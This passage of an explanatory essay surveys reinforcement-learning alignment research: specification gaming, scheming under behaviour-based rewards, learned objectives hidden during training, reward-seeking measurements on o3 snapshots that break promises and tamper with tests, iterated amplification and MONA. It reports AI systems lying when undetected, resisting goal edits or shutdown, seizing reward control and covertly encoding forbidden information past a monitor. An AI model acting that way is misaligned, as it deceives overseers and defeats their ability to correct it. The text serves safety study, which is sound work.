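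Silver and Sutton propose a reward that a neural network computes from real measurements and corrects over time using users' satisfaction. For a user who asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes replies that an agent could earn a high step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. Researchers call earning reward in such unintended ways specification gaming, and systems already do it in harmless forms. In one boat-racing game, a program collected points by driving its burning boat in circles.

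Even a correct reward would leave a second problem, called goal misgeneralisation. A planner usually compares plans using its learned value function, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings the value function closer to the reward in situations the system has encountered, but a new plan may lead to unfamiliar situations where the two differ. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with alcoholism take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward.

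The departure is welcome in this example, but it is a problem for a programmer who relies on the reward to control a system. When the value function wrongly favours a bad Go move, the program loses a game and training corrects the estimate, but the correction would come too late if the function wrongly favoured copying the system to another computer.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in use would fail for a powerful planner. These functions depend only on what the system visibly does, so they cannot distinguish honesty from undetected lying. Suppose overseers catch nine lies in ten, and the reward is 1 for an undetected lie and −10 for a detected one. A system that never lies earns 0, and one that always lies averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9 per opportunity. A system that lies only when nobody will notice averages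 0.1, slightly more than the honest one.

Training may not produce that third policy. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often misses the best available strategy. But conditional preferences are not hard to learn. Byrnes points out that MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. Catching and punishing more lies might only teach a system to predict better when it will be caught. Byrnes compares such a system to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes but would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open.

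Making the value function more accurate doesn't solve the problem either, as Byrnes explains in *The technical alignment problem* (2026). A value function that predicted reward perfectly would assign a very high value to a plan to seize control of the reward signal, while one that didn't would lead the system to pursue something other than its reward. Byrnes sees more promise in rewards that depend partly on what the system is thinking, but doesn't yet have a design that works. Such rewards would also require a way to read the system's thoughts.

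Today, programmers can switch off a badly behaved program, change its reward and retrain it. Byrnes expects this to work until a system can plan around it. AlphaGo could not have resisted a change of goal, because its model contains only a Go board. A future system whose model includes its programmers could predict that they will edit its goal, and treat the edit as an obstacle to achieving that goal. The warning therefore depends on how well future systems plan and how much of the world they model. Asterisk points out that if large language models prove sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

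### Steering through the critic

If the learned value function decides between plans, engineers might be able to change a system's goals by editing that function. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) proposes a way to do this. People could ask a system to think about human flourishing, for example, and then strengthen the connections from whatever concepts were active to the value function, which Herd calls the critic. The critic would then favour plans that involved those concepts, and would gradually train the policy, or actor, to match.

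Herd says that people would still have to decide which goals to install and find the right concepts inside the network, and that the values might shift later as the system kept learning. A commenter on the essay objects that a person's reward circuitry would rate heroin highly, while their dislike of it, which comes from their history, sits in the actor. Herd replies that the critic trained the actor, and that the critic also supplies the judgement directly whenever someone thinks through the consequences of a plan.

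AlphaGo gives each of them some support. Reversing the value network's output is a crude version of Herd's edit, and it quickly redirects the search near the root. But the prior still favors winning moves, so part of the goal sits in the actor.

In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, Leela Chess Zero's policy output dropped winning moves that its value output still favoured. An engineer who edited only the value output would have left the policy's preference for safety in place. Editing the value output is therefore not enough in a system that acts without search. In a system that searches, the edit also has to work in unfamiliar positions, where learned value functions have often failed.

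### A planner with a goal of its own

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) consider how training might produce a network that searches for good actions without having been programmed to do so. A learned objective would guide this search, and it could differ from the reward as long as pursuing it led to high reward in training. In their most worrying case, the network understands that it is in training and behaves well to avoid modification, so that it can pursue its own objective later.

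Existing systems support each half of the first claim separately. The *Sokoban* agent learned to plan by a model-free method, but its plans move boxes onto targets, which is what its training rewarded.

An agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. The usual example is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not favour the intended one. The experiment does not show that the agent planned, since a simple habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

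So training can create a planner, and also behaviour aimed at the wrong goal. But neither experiment shows a learned planner working out how to achieve an unintended goal, and neither agent represented the fact that it was being trained. Neither experiment comes close to showing a network that hides its objective.

### Does the reward itself become the goal?

The coin experiment also counts against the idea that an agent trained on reward will want reward. The agent pursued neither the coin nor the points that came with it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this should be the normal outcome. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and expects few trained agents to become one.

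In an algorithm such as REINFORCE, the return only sets the size of the policy update. AlphaGo's self-play policy takes in a board position and outputs move probabilities, and it never receives the reward as an input. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button at the time, the press does not strengthen thoughts about the button.

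Turner argues that selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward does not necessarily make reward their goal, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people do not make that their main aim. Some theorems show that a learner must reach the policy with the highest reward, but they assume, as Q-learning's guarantee does, that the learner tries everything, and a real-world robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

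Turner thinks a system's goals might still be hard to change. A capable robot that cared about tidying might refuse to press its own button because that would alter what it cares about. In a note to the essay, Quintin Pope adds that such a system would probably want control of the button, to prevent updates it didn't endorse. Turner and Byrnes largely agree on this point, although they start from different accounts of what reward does.

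Turner limited the essay to model-free methods such as REINFORCE, but suggested that its main lessons hold more widely. AlphaZero is a harder case because it searches. Critics point out that a search that followed every line to the end of the game would find the true results and choose whatever led to reward, so the network only saves time. The reply is that a real search stops early and compares the network's estimates, so it selects moves by whatever those estimates track, which could be winning or something that usually accompanied winning in training.

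KataGo's failures show that the answer depends on how far the search gets. A little search defeated the early-pass trick because it reached the actual score. Far more search often failed to save the rings because it still relied on mistaken estimates. The critics are right about unlimited search, but in the searches that programs can run, the learned values often determine the move.

### Reversing what a model believes about its grader

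Language models make the dispute more pressing because they can represent their own training. Their training text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, and many of their training tasks come with a grader, a program that scores the answer. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which a model had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

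*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by the same team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a systematic test for reward-seeking. The researchers define this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The test resembles telling AlphaGo to lose, because the researchers reverse one possible source of the goal and measure whether the behaviour changes to match.

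To teach each model what the grader wants, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which the claim was true. Telling the model in a prompt would be unreliable, because it might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

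A single belief would not have been enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may start to use them because it assumes that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wants feature f and some other authority wants the opposite, and the second learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other authority wants f

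A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. On three coding-style questions, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whether the other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later snapshots had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

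They then set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The figures give the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
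| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers checked the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested a version that had learned to tamper with test files after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded it for passing software tests. Its average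 gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a similarly trained version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

These results weaken Turner's prediction but don't refute it. Turner's claim is about what an agent primarily values, whereas Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it values the grader's approval only as a means to something else. Turner also allowed for exceptions, writing that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since these help with every task, and that starting from a pretrained language model could change the outcome. Both conditions apply to o3. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in which more varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare.

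The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In the early snapshot, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The snapshots also had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Byrnes thinks the friendliness of today's chat models is some evidence of what they are like, because most of their behaviour comes from human text. That text plays a role like AlphaGo's human-derived prior, which gave the program people's goals without any reward. Byrnes expects further reinforcement learning to dilute the influence of human text, and the trend in the o3 run is consistent with that.

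Reward-seeking could also make goals harder to change by training. When developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this grader penalises lies, and keep lying when it expects no grader. Højmark and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and cite preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

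## Could AlphaGo Zero's training loop keep a system under human direction?

Any method that trains on rewards risks producing a model that learns to please its grader. Iterated amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano, uses no reward. It keeps AlphaGo Zero's training loop but replaces the tree search with a person who answers hard questions using copies of the current model as assistants. The model then learns to give the same answers on its own, which makes its copies better assistants in the next round.

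### From tree search to a person with assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transport system. Nobody can judge such designs reliably at a glance, and the results would take about ten years to observe. In the amplification step, a person asks one copy of the model which design costs less, another which serves passengers better, and a third what could go wrong, and then weighs the answers. In the distillation step, the model learns to predict the person's final answer directly from the question.

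| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgement | The network's move probabilities and value | The model's answer to a question |
| Amplification | A search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network | A person who divides the question and puts the parts to copies of the model |
| Distillation | The network learns the search's shares of visits | The model learns the person's final answer |
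| Next round | A better network guides the search | Better copies assist the person |
| Outside check | The rules decide who won | None |

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) considers whether a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's could keep a system aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users want. It is hard to find a reward function that captures what people want, but AlphaGo Zero's policy improves by imitating a stronger version of itself. If each improvement left the system's aims unchanged, repeating the process could make the system very capable while keeping it aligned. Letting a well-meaning policy think for longer might preserve alignment, but Christiano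 does not think a tree search that pursued a simple goal in the real world would.

A contributor to the LessWrong forum objects that the post misdescribes AlphaGo Zero. The post's wording suggests that the search begins only after the networks are trained, which was true only of the original AlphaGo. The post also describes the amplification step as a tree search plus a rollout, but AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts.

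The objections are correct, but the first matters little because the post goes on to describe the loop properly. The second matters more because the error it points out obscures where the true result of a game enters AlphaGo Zero. This happens mainly in training, when the network learns to predict the winners of finished games, and iterated amplification has no equivalent step.

### Learning without a winner

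A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that every game of Go produces a winner, which stops AlphaGo Zero's judgements from drifting away from reality. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied, accepting that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification, and so more likely to be stable.

In iterated amplification, the goal is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines the answers. Suppose the person always underestimates the cost of maintaining a railway. The model learns the same underestimate, and in the next round the assistants repeat it to the person. In Go, a comparable misjudgement would usually lose games, and the results would correct it.

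Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Engineers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then run the second network for longer and repeat the process. If longer runs eventually stop improving play, this procedure will stop working too, and without the results of games, training has no measure of whether the network is improving.

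Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. But he expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether the loop could work without correct answers to learn from. They used a hand-written program in place of the person, and chose five problems whose answers they could compute to score the results.

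In one task, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the goal is to find where an item ends up after a given number of steps. To find where item 5 is after 32 steps, the program first uses a copy of the model to find where it is after 16. If the result is item 41, the program uses the copy again to find where item 41 is after 16 steps, which gives the final answer. The program can look up single steps, so it can work out two or three steps without the model. Once the model has learned those answers, the program can handle up to seven steps, then 15, 31 and 63.

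Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The program answered questions with the help of the model, producing a record of each subquestion and answer.
2. A second network learned from these records to imitate the program's decisions.
3. The imitator, also helped by copies of the model, answered many more questions.
4. The model learned to predict the imitator's final answers directly from the questions.

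The imitator is meant to save the person's time, which would be the scarce resource in a real application. The last column below shows how many times each task used the hand-written program.

| Task | What the model had to find | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by other variables | 6,000 |
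| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a connected group of points | 20,000 |

The model learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than one trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to divide a question. However, amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

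The experiments show that the loop can be stable when someone already knows a correct way to divide the problem. The program also received true answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single step leads, so the model's answers were based on facts. Christiano and colleagues state that the results provide no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real problems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as being at a very early stage.

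### Dividing up real tasks

OpenAI later tried the approach with people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). It trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise short sections of a novel and then to summarise the summaries. People could use the model's summaries of the parts to judge its work quickly, without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5 per cent of books.

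Language models can also divide tasks themselves. A recursive language model keeps a long text outside its prompt, examines it with code, and calls itself on parts of it. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes, each call solves a subproblem in its own context and returns only the answer. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and long delays. These systems amplify a model's ability, but no person directs how they divide the work.

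*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a method in which an AI system divides a task and people help with the parts. Correct answers to the parts don't help if the parts leave out what the task asked. The method got every task wrong that involved deciding whether an assistant in a conversation was being deceptive. The AI system had divided each of these tasks into questions about the topic of the conversation, with none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In some logic puzzles, it translated every statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

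In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, as part of a study with 416 human raters. Accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent. But on questions the AI model got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On one dataset the model had already filled in answers to 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so the method may not have caused the whole drop. It is still a bad sign for iterated amplification, which relies on the person to notice when the copies are wrong.

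### Does distillation preserve what the person wanted?

Distillation trains the model to match the person's answers, but a network that gives the right answers in training may still have learned an objective of its own. Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's post, thinks making this step safe is the hardest part of the proposal.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals. A perfect imitation of a well-meaning person would add no hidden behaviour, but one that is only good enough to fool a human inspector could add anything the inspector can't detect.

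Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation. He replies that the amplified system is more capable than the model it trains, so it may be able to find hidden side effects if it can also examine the model's internal workings. Engineers would also need ways to find the situations in which the model is most likely to behave badly. Christiano considers both problems hard, and told Yudkowsky that proving either one unsolvable would largely defeat the proposal.

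These precautions could also make the method too slow to compete. Ofer gave a 30 per cent chance that an aligned system built this way would take at most ten times as long to develop as an unrestricted one, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, likewise expects a system optimised for both efficiency and safety to be less efficient than one optimised for efficiency alone. These are personal estimates, but Christiano agrees that efficiency is crucial and says that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail.

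Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers the opposite possibility, that distillation could remove misalignment. Training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's outputs can reproduce most of the stronger model's performance with little compute, and some of its unwanted tendencies might not carry over.

### Do small errors build up?

In the permutation task, an answer for 32 steps depends on sixteen two-step answers. If each is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the final answer is right about 85 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each further level of division.

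One remedy is to put each subquestion to three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the copies err independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But copies of the same network will often share a mistake, just as KataGo had the same blind spot on both sides of its self-play games.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when tests have a time limit, a system can also get worse over many rounds even if every new version passes. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task for it to count, but leaves it unable to solve one of the tasks that is still too slow. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit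 would reveal the loss.

Repeated distillation has had problems in practice too. *ReSAIL* (2026) studies language-model agents that learn to reproduce, without extra information, what they did when they had it. Repeating this cycle did not guarantee continued improvement.

### Can every problem be divided?

Yudkowsky doubts that many limited assistants can do the work of one deep thinker. Suppose each assistant can learn algebra in a day but then has to stop. Together they must invent an advanced optimisation method that requires calculus, which none of them has time to understand. They might manage it by mechanically following a larger program, but their good intentions would not carry over to the result, because none of them could tell what the method was for.

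Christiano agrees that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, but thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation and aims to combine the assistants without introducing that optimisation. Christiano thinks the dispute is about how far thinking can be divided, and wants to settle it by experiment on simple tasks.

The 2018 paper adds that dividing a problem doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something better to imitate. The finished model doesn't have to divide the problem at all, because it can learn to solve it as a whole. This makes oversight harder, since a person can read the subquestions in the training records but not in the finished network.

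In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai raises a related problem about teaching a system to be corrigible, which roughly means helping the user and keeping the user in control. If the person teaching it sees a lot of material at once, some of it might manipulate them and corrupt what the system learns. If they see only small pieces, they may not know enough to understand what the user wants. For example, people who each see a single word of a sentence can't translate an idiom. Dai could not see a clear way to avoid both dangers. The failed deception tests show that the second danger does occur, at least when a model divides the task badly.

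### MONA: judging each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which keeps rewards but does not use later ones to train earlier actions. It targets multi-step reward hacking, which is specification gaming that takes more than one step.

Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds expected future rewards to an action's immediate reward, MONA adds an overseer's approval:

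r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the merit of each step. In Go, this would mean training a policy on a teacher's rating of every move and ignoring who won.

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

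- **Writing tests and code.** A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. It can cheat by writing tests that are correct but too easy.
- **Loan applications.** A language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The data are artificial, and nationality always predicts the correct decision, so hiding it in the text raises the reward.
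- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view and push in two.

In Camera Dropbox, each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If the honest route delivers one box in 10 steps, its total reward is 0.90. If the dishonest route delivers two boxes in 25 steps, its total is 1.75. Ordinary training passes the reward for the second box back to the step that blocked the camera. Under MONA, that step receives only its own reward of −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, so the agent has no reason to take it unless the overseer approves.

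Ordinary training produced reward hacking in all three environments, and MONA did not. In the programming task, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward but did worse on independent tests. In the loan task, it learned to describe the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, without mentioning nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

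The researchers built these environments to make cheating possible, and they told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In one run of the loan experiment, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still encoded it covertly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the monitor taught the agent to hide nationality. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention it.

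MONA stops working if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its text. An overseer could instead use a more capable predictor to judge each step, and an amplified system might serve as that predictor. But the predictor might detect the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without revealing the reason to the overseer.

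MONA's main drawback is that it is unlikely to find good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way. MONA could still exceed human performance, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and fixing bad behaviour is usually enough.

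Their Camera Dropbox tests assumed an overseer with good foresight, sometimes with random errors added. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this overseer with learned classifiers:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

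The first two rows come from the original researchers' data. The agent with the learned overseer did not cheat, but it usually failed to complete the task. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low score may be due to too little training rather than a flaw in learned approval.
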